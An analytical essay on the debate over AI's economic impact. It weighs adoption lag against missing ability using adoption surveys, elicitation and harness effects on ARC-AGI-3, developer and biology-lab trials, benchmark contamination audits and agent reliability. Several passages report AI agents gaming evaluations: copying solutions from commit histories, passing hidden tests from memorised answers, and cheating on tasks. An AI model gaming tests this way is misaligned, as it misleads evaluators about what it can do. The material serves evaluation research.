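The lag explanation assumes that AI is spreading slowly. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, disputed this in the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He cited a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers already used it for coding. In his view, Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, but the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads.

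Alexander thinks AI spreads easily because it resembles a person, so a lawyer can consult it like a paralegal. Patel agrees that a humanlike AI would spread easily, but they disagree about how far AI has spread. Patel thinks it has not spread far and concludes that it is not humanlike enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that citing figures like Alexander's confuses deployment with diffusion, because the figures don't show how much people use AI or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

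Both sets of figures can be correct, because "uses AI" covers everything from one question a month to a redesigned office. Alexander's objection to counting hours is also fair. He points out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it changed how they shop. But the 79%, like the 76% of doctors mentioned earlier, doesn't measure how much the work has changed.

The thinking models also complicate the case for a lasting lag. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The capability already existed, but having to select it from a menu had kept people from using it, and OpenAI removed that barrier with one product update. Some barriers are evidently much weaker than medical licensing or air traffic control.

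Newer surveys disagree just as widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, counts firms and can also weight them by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of individuals. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of people who had taken part in a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses.

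| What the figure counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in some business function | 18% | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same firms, weighted by employees | 32% | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| People who use generative AI for work | about 41% | Nov 2025 | Allen |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 23.8% | Sept 2026 | Kent Applied |
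| Businesses that pay for an AI product | more than half | Sept 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| Small businesses in the Goldman Sachs programme that use AI | 86% | Aug 2026 | The Tribune |
| Those in the programme that have fully integrated it | 15% | Aug 2026 | The Tribune |

The two September figures probably describe different groups of businesses, since more than half can hardly be paying for AI if fewer than a quarter have used it in the past two weeks. The Goldman Sachs figures are more informative to compare because they come from a single group. Nearly everyone in that group uses AI, but few have built their business around it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction well. But the other owners may not have got round to it, or they may have tried and found that AI wasn't good enough.

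### What would tell a lag from a missing ability

If committees, old software and regulations cause the delay, it should be shorter at a start-up, which has fewer of them, than at a bank. If AI is missing an ability, that should hold back both equally.

Large firms use AI more than small ones, although on a simple version of the lag explanation, small firms should be ahead because they have less bureaucracy. In Willison's averages of Census results up to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four employees and 21.1% of those with five to nine. In the McKinsey survey, the share of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue who reported using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. So bureaucracy doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. These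 results are weaker evidence against the J-curve, because large firms can more easily afford the investment it requires. A large firm also has more departments, and it can answer yes if only one of them uses AI.

App marketplaces offer a better test, because an independent developer can publish an app without persuading an employer to reorganise. AI has helped developers publish many more apps, but total use of new apps hasn't grown, and a larger share of them fail to find even a modest audience. This is some evidence that slow-changing organisations aren't the only reason for AI's limited economic impact. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether customers need more than three months to discover them. It would help to compare the ratings of equally visible apps from before and after AI agents, and to study what freelancers finish and earn with AI.

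If the slow impact is a lag, AI companies should show large gains first, since they face the fewest barriers. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer seems to fit, but it is weak evidence unless Anthropic also shows a similar rise in finished research or products. Ordinary developers in the GitHub study gained as much code from one generation of coding agents and released only 20% more software.

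If the slow impact is a lag, firms should also adopt AI about when they expect to. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. Early in 2025 about 9% planned to, and the share using it had reached that level by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A government working paper, reported by TechInformed, made the same comparison over a longer period. In late 2023 businesses expected use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their forecasts were more accurate by late 2025, when just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later and just over 21% turned out to be.

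Adoption is therefore roughly on time, but its effects are not. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, while 39% expected a reduction in the following year. If the share reporting a reduction in 2027 is again less than half the share that expected one, a lag will be a less believable explanation.

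The best evidence for a lag comes from organisations that have changed how they work. Among the roughly 6% that gained most from AI in the McKinsey survey, nearly three quarters had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. The lag explanation predicts this pattern. But that 6% is only 92 respondents, who judged both the redesign and the gain themselves. Companies may also redesign their work because AI is already helping them, and McKinsey sells advice on redesign. A trial that assigned the redesign to offices at random would be more convincing.

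Self-reported gains need particular care. A column from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, finds that the productivity gains firms attribute to AI are larger than those implied by the changes in revenue and employment they also attribute to it. The column suggests that output is delayed and that revenue misses some improvements in quality, which is again a lag explanation. Firms might also overestimate the benefits.

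The most direct test would hold the model fixed. If reorganisation is what's missing, a firm that keeps using the same model should gain more each year as its staff adapt. If ability is missing, most of the gain should come when the firm switches to a better model. The GitHub study is a partial version of this test, and the gains it found followed the release dates of major models. Developers released about 10% more software with autocomplete alone, and 30% more after they had also adopted the two later generations of agents. Better tools clearly mattered, which favours Patel's view. But in every generation most of the extra code was never released, and a better model will change that only if it can also review the code and the firm lets it.

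## Failed tests: is there ability that nobody has drawn out yet?

When a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. People who hold the rapid-transformation view often prefer the second explanation. They may say that the testers wrote a poor prompt, gave the model no tools or too little computing time, or handed it to people who hadn't learned how to use it. These are all faults of elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and spending used to get a model to show what it can do.

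AI companies explain disappointing results at work in the same way. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blamed how workers use AI, according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). He said they give it tasks that are too small, such as looking something up, or too big, such as solving a billion-dollar problem.

### Capability overhang

OpenAI calls the unused ability a "capability overhang", but it defines the term in two ways. In one paper, it means the gap between what the tools can do and what a typical user does with them. In OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), it means the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them.

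The first definition of overhang is mainly about elicitation, while the second is broader and includes organisational delay. If a firm's staff use AI expertly but every release waits for one overworked reviewer, the firm has no overhang under the first definition and a large one under the second. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the second definition almost as it stands.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Fidji Simo of OpenAI have made similar arguments, which The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* summarises as the claim that models are more capable than the people using them. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that OpenAI talks about a gap to avoid admitting that it has no clear market for its product. Evans may be right about the motive, but the size of the gap is a separate question. Measuring it requires finding out what the models can do, and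 the result depends heavily on how they are tested.

### How elicitation changes a result

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. People can solve all the games. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8%.

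OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol had only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

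Extra computing time usually improves results, but not steadily. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a newer model scored 35.2% with its reasoning effort set to "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at "max". The "max" run was also the cheapest of the six. Testing only at "low" would have led to badly underestimating the model.

Tools can matter as much, though their effect is often hard to isolate. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments to make a protein more cheaply. Its results improved most when the team gave it access to the internet, a computer and data-analysis tools. But the team also improved two of the laboratory materials at that point, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the tools.

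A harness can also do some of the model's work for it. The website Noqta reports that ARC Prize tried a harness built around particular public games, and that with it Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. Most of the ability behind the 97.1% presumably came from whoever built the harness.

### Why the claim needs a budget

One success would prove that there is some way to get a model to do a task, but no number of failures can refute that claim, because the next prompt might work. Popper counted unrestricted existence claims of this kind as unfalsifiable.

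The claim that a model has ability nobody has drawn out yet becomes testable once someone states how much effort, money and time should be enough to draw it out. For example, someone might claim that two engineers with a month and $20,000 can get a certain model to complete 80 of 100 listed tasks, using only settings available to any customer. If the model completes only 30, the claim is false. The model might still do better with a year and a million dollars, but that is a different claim, and less useful to most employers.

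Even without a budget, failures are some evidence that a model lacks an ability. If you think there is a 60% chance that the model has the ability, and that a serious attempt would then bring it out half the time, each failed attempt halves the odds. The probability falls to 43% after one failure, 27% after two and 16% after three. This assumes that the attempts differ, since trying the same prompt three times is closer to one attempt. A careless attempt that would bring out the ability only one time in twenty should lower your 60% to just 59% if it fails.

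Testers also have to enforce the budget. ARC Prize's testing policy limits spending to $10,000 per run, but every run ARC Prize lists for the newer model cost more, from about $17,000 to almost $50,000. A success at $17,000 shows that the model has the ability, but not that anyone can draw it out for $10,000.

### Two scores for the same model

The newer model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On launch day, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same non-public set of games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the reasoning and summarises long conversations.

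A test by ARC Prize, which has no model to sell, supports OpenAI's explanation of Sol's low score. If deleting the reasoning held Sol back, keeping it should help other models too, even when someone else runs the test. ARC Prize found that keeping it raised the score by 37 percentage points. The settings were not made for the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge about it. But he told The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if the tester reports them and the cost.

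Poor elicitation explained only some of Sol's missing score, however. Even with both settings, Sol scored 38.3%, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. Most of the remaining points required a better model.

People disagree about which of Astra's two scores measures the model. ARC Prize reports both because it thinks they measure different things. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal equipment, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only that. OpenAI prefers tests that use the same settings as its products. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. It points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness.

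TNW's distinction is less clear-cut than it sounds, because any developer can use these settings, as TNW acknowledges. The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether Astra can solve the games, since the harness supplied memory but no knowledge of the puzzles. The fair way to measure progress since Sol is to compare Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, because both scores come from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage was among the many reports that compared 99.9% with 7.8% instead.

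TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also worry about "benchmaxxing", their term for when a company keeps re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. Choosing the best run changed little in this case, because Astra's six Provider Adapter scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, but it would have mattered a great deal if the 99.9% had come from one lucky run.

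### When a weak test makes a model look weak

Capability sceptics can make the opposite mistake and report a failure of elicitation as a limit of the model. Before OpenAI changed the settings, Sol's 7.8% would have looked like good evidence that language models can't learn from experience. GPT-5.5, its predecessor, scored 0.4%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had examined how such models fail, and OpenAI started from that work. It agreed that the model didn't look very bright, but traced much of the confusion to the lost memory. (Learning a puzzle game in one sitting is still far less than learning a job over several months, so Patel's argument about on-the-job learning survives.)

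A company selling a model has a reason to keep adjusting the settings after a bad result, whereas a critic who expected the model to fail may stop there. A failure reported by a critic after little testing therefore deserves as much suspicion as a company's best score. A careful tester would report that the model failed with certain settings at a certain cost, and say that it "cannot" do the task only if serious attempts have also failed.

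The mistake is more dangerous in safety testing. If testers draw out too little of what a model can do, a company may release it believing that it can't help anyone cause harm.

### Developers who were slower with AI

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had sped them up. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

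Someone who expects rapid transformation can reply that the models were old, the developers had too little practice with them, or the sample was small. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, because both confidence intervals include a 9% increase in task time. Bowley (2026) warned in *METR’s developer productivity research* about posts that presented the 18% as an established gain.

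METR considers the new data unreliable, largely because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial so as not to risk doing them without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates. But it calls the data only very weak evidence of how much the gain has grown since early 2025.

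The developers' reluctance shows that they expected a large gain, but it doesn't prove there was one. The first trial found that developers could be wrong even about whether they had sped up or slowed down. A later survey, METR (2026), has the same weakness because it relies on self-reports. Respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed, and estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the 1.3 estimate was about value rather than speed and the respondents may have differed from the trial's developers. But METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

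The follow-up also doesn't separate the first two replies, because by late 2025 developers had both newer models and more practice. Only a lack of practice in the first study would mean that the early-2025 models had an ability nobody had drawn out. METR could test this by giving today's practised developers the old models. If they worked faster with those models than without AI, poor elicitation would be a good explanation of the 2025 result. The follow-up doesn't settle the third reply either. It covered more than 800 tasks, but a larger sample can't correct for developers leaving out the tasks that suit AI best.

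### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025 AI models were beating experts on written questions about laboratory problems in virology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models could also help beginners do the laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the steps of producing a virus. The researchers had the models' safety filters switched off, so the filters can't explain a poor result.

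Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it. One of the trial's authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk.

The sample was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The chance of finding no significant difference was therefore 64% if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% if AI had no effect (assuming the usual 5% threshold). The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence against even a doubling. The exact counts are slightly stronger evidence against it, because the group with AI did slightly worse. When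 the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A useful benefit is therefore still possible, but an enormous one is unlikely.

Inexperienced users are another possible explanation. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. A written virology test also suggests that novices lose much of what a model knows. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports average scores of 22% for experts and 28% for novices with AI, while the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. (Those may have been better models than the novices had.)

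Hong and colleagues could check a simple version of this explanation, that people didn't use the models enough. On growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more heavily did no better. More skilful use might still have helped. A trial could test that directly by giving one group several weeks of training and another four hours.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) partly tested the explanation based on older models by re-examining the participants' conversations and notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another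 four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

The models had often given wrong advice on this step, which needed no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poor prompts. This gives some support to people who blamed the older models, but it undermines the claim that those models already had the ability. Better users could have got the right answers where a better prompt would have produced them, but not where the model was too weak.

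Correct advice also doesn't guarantee that a beginner will follow it successfully, so only another trial can show whether the newer models help. The first trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, during which companies released four new frontier models. At that pace, every such trial will be out of date when it appears, and people can always reply that the models were old. Those who give that reply could predict now what the next trial will find. The trial author who wrote for METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect. If someone predicts at least that much for novices using 2026 models and the trial finds two points, they can't attribute the result to the 2025 models again.

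## High scores that do not carry over to work: contamination and unreliability

People who expect slow progress also have to explain surprises, because models often score much higher than they thought possible. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Holders of the normal-technology view and capability sceptics may reply that the answers leaked, that the test measures the wrong thing, or that a good average hides unreliable work. People often run these replies together, but each predicts something different:

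- If a model saw the answers in training, which is called contamination, it should do worse on new questions that are equally hard.
- If the test has poor construct validity, the model should do just as well on new questions of the same kind, but its high score won't mean that it can do the job.
- If the model is unreliable, it should sometimes fail a task it has already solved, although nothing about the task has changed.

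### How much a leak can explain

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions by itself and has memorised the answers to 20% of all the questions. It gets those right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. On new questions of the same difficulty, it would score 60%. Anyone who claims a test leaked should therefore be able to estimate how far the score would drop on new questions.

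The same calculation can test whether memorisation explains the whole rise on SWE-bench Pro. If the models' real ability had stayed at 23.3%, they would have needed to memorise about 74% of the tasks to score 80.3%. When OpenAI looked for memorised solutions in early 2026, it found some on SWE-bench Pro, but no model could reproduce a complete reference solution word for word. Memorisation on that scale therefore seems unlikely, although remembering part of a solution can also help a model solve a task.

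An agent can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to their code. If such copying was common, it could explain more of the rise in scores than memorization could. It is also easier to prevent, because testers can delete the commit history but can't remove what a model learned in training.

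### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified, an older test, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug that the project's programmers have already fixed, or a feature they have already added, and has to change the code to do the same. It passes if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

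OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one specific way of writing the solution. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three, because the original programmers had fixed all three at once.

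These flaws make scores too low. Since 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set, a model that failed all of them could not score above 83.6%. The slow progress just below that level may therefore reveal more about the tests than about the models. (The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a model had found hard.)

Contamination makes scores too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a problem in the Django software, required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had probably gained this parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2. The model had evidently learned from training data what the hidden tests would look for. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the set, so such knowledge could add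 roughly that much to a score.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem. All three could reproduce parts of the original solution or the problem description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated, word for word, a comment that a programmer had written in the code.

The two faults make each other worse. A test that requires an unmentioned function name fails a capable model that was not trained on the answer, but passes one that has memorised it. Scores can then rise because newer models were trained on more of the answers, even if they are no better at programming. OpenAI concluded that further increases in SWE-bench Verified scores no longer reflected meaningful gains in ability, and stopped reporting them. It still thinks the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress in its early days, and its conclusion about later gains does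 not imply that models reached the first 70% by memorising answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outside audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

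OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it includes tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark has faults that mostly make tasks harder to pass. A model that failed every task with such a fault could score at most about 77%, but the best score was 80.3%, so some models must have passed tasks whose instructions left out or misstated something the tests required. They may have guessed it from the surrounding code, remembered it or copied it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

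Broken tasks can lower a score as well as raise it, so someone who dismisses the 80.3% because 30% of the tasks are broken has to show that leaks and lenient tests raised the score by more than strict tests lowered it. OpenAI counted several times as many tasks that are unfair to the model as tasks that are too easy on it.

### Problems whose answers nobody knew

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test made up entirely of unsolved mathematics problems, so there are no existing answers to leak. Epoch AI is a research group that measures AI progress. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 65 that were important, difficult and still open in August 2026. These are written as 68 formal statements, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that allows a computer to check every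 step. The model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The computing for these five solutions cost over $220,000 across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

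Others have since made more progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 problems solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. No model Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, so none should have been trained on a solution.

The models solved two of the 68 problems, and even one solution would be hard to explain if models only repeated answers from their training data. They could consult 476,000 mathematics papers and presumably drew on known methods, but mathematicians do that too, and it isn't contamination. There were also earlier results of this kind. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's solution of another Erdős question, the unit distance problem, as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced ten further advances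 by Astra in August. Unlike Epoch AI's test, however, OpenAI's announcements don't show how many attempts failed, because OpenAI tests its own models privately.

The difficulty of the problems could account for the entire gap between the 3% score and the high scores on older mathematics tests, so sceptics can't assume that leaked answers explain it. Professional mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, and writing a proof in Lean is a large task in itself. The proof about unit distances ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. To measure the effect of a leak, testers need new questions that are about as hard as the old ones.

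The protection is also temporary, because later models may learn the published solutions. Epoch AI can then leave out the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This makes the test smaller each time, and the remaining problems will tend to be the hardest.

### Does passing the test mean that AI can do the job?

A test with no leaks and no broken tasks can still be a poor guide to performance at work. Both author teams accept that there is a gap between benchmark scores and useful work, but they disagree about its size. Narayanan and Kapoor write in Asterisk that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to be able to do virtually everything people do, more likely than not within a decade.

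The gap exists partly because test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, which tend to be self-contained and have a right answer. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from early 2025, used the difference between such tasks and messier work to tell a slow future from a fast one. In its slow scenario, AI keeps improving at neatly packaged problems in mathematics and programming, but the gains don't extend much further. In its fast scenario, AI also gets better at tasks like drafting a marketing campaign after searching a company's files for the brand guidelines and the results of past campaigns.

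The post quotes Narayanan's view that the truly hard problems for AI tend to be the ones that benchmarks don't measure. He may well be right, but this claim can easily become impossible to refute. Once somebody turns a hard problem into a benchmark and a model passes, it no longer counts as unmeasured, and a sceptic can point to the problems that still are. Anyone who relies on the claim should name some of the unmeasured problems now and say what would count as solving them.

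Researchers could measure this gap in software by mixing 200 changes by an AI agent that passed a benchmark's tests with changes by human programmers, and asking the project's maintainers which they would accept, without telling them who wrote what. Suppose the maintainers accept 90% of the human changes. If they also accept 85% of the agent's, passing the tests is nearly as good as doing that part of the job, but if they accept only 30%, it isn't. Repeating the study with each new generation of models would show whether the gap was closing. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that it will stay wide even when benchmark scores approach 100%, while *AI 2027* implies that it will shrink.

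Better tests can remove part of the gap. OpenAI now favours benchmarks like its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge the whole result. Private tasks are less likely to leak, and a good answer doesn't fail because of an unexpected function name, but this kind of testing is slow and expensive.

Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues want researchers to go further and test agents on long, real projects, in what they call open-world evaluations. In AI as Normal Technology they argue that benchmarks can't cover such projects, partly because of the cost. An open-world evaluation often consists of a single run with a written account of what the agent did, so they want testers to follow stricter rules. Their complaints about Google's operating system suggest these rules might require testers to publish the logs, define what counts as human help,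 and report the trial runs that came before the successful one. Even then, one success can't show how often the agent would succeed if given the same project again.

### What one error in a hundred costs

An agent that works alone has to get a long series of steps right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the agent completes *n* steps without an error with probability *p*ⁿ.

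| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Agents that are 99% and 99.9% accurate score almost the same on a benchmark of one-step questions. On a task that requires 100 correct steps in a row, the first agent fails most of the time and the second usually succeeds.

Real agents may do better or worse than the table shows, because it assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are unrelated. An agent that checks its work and repairs nine out of ten errors raises its success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, so it completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%. Errors can also cluster. An agent might get every step right on 99 tasks and every step wrong on the hundredth, which still averages 99% per step but completes 99% of the tasks.

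Long sessions can also create new errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after it behaved more and more strangely in long ones. The 37% is therefore a useful warning but not a measurement, which would require testing the agent on tasks with 100 steps.

Time horizons come closer to such a test because they relate success to the length of the task. But a horizon at a 50% success rate is the length of task that the agent fails half the time, and few employers would leave it alone with such a task. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. Its success rate on a task of *t* hours is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/10, which gives these horizons:

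- at 80% success, about 3 hours and 13 minutes
- at 99% success, just under 9 minutes
- at 99.9% success, about 52 seconds

An enthusiast could call this a ten-hour agent and a sceptic could call it a nine-minute agent, based on the same test results. If testers found its 80% horizon was far below three hours, that would suggest it also fails many short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

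Testers also have to decide how to score runs in which an agent cheats. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if the testers count cheating as success, 50% if they count it as failure and 62.5% if they leave those runs out. Counting cheating as failure seems right for judging what an employer could rely on the agent to do. But it may underestimate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut.

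### Measuring whether agents are reliable

Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan, used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative and can change bookings or issue refunds.

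The agents attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the tools fail. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. From the results they calculated twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score leaves safety out, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

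The measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks every time and one that solves each task 60% of the time both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.04. A firm could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but it could not do this with the second, which fails 40% of the time on every task.

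Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The agents usually coped when a tool failed, but many still had trouble when a request was reworded. Their stated confidence now matches their average success rate more closely, but they are not much better at telling which of their answers are wrong, which is what a supervisor would most like to know. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

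Whether the gains in reliability are "small" depends partly on the scale. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The contrast between the two measures is smaller if we compare how far agents fall short of a perfect score. The least accurate agent's error rate is about four times that of the most accurate, while the least reliable agent's shortfall is about 2.4 times that of the most reliable. Reliability still lags behind accuracy on this scale, but by much less.

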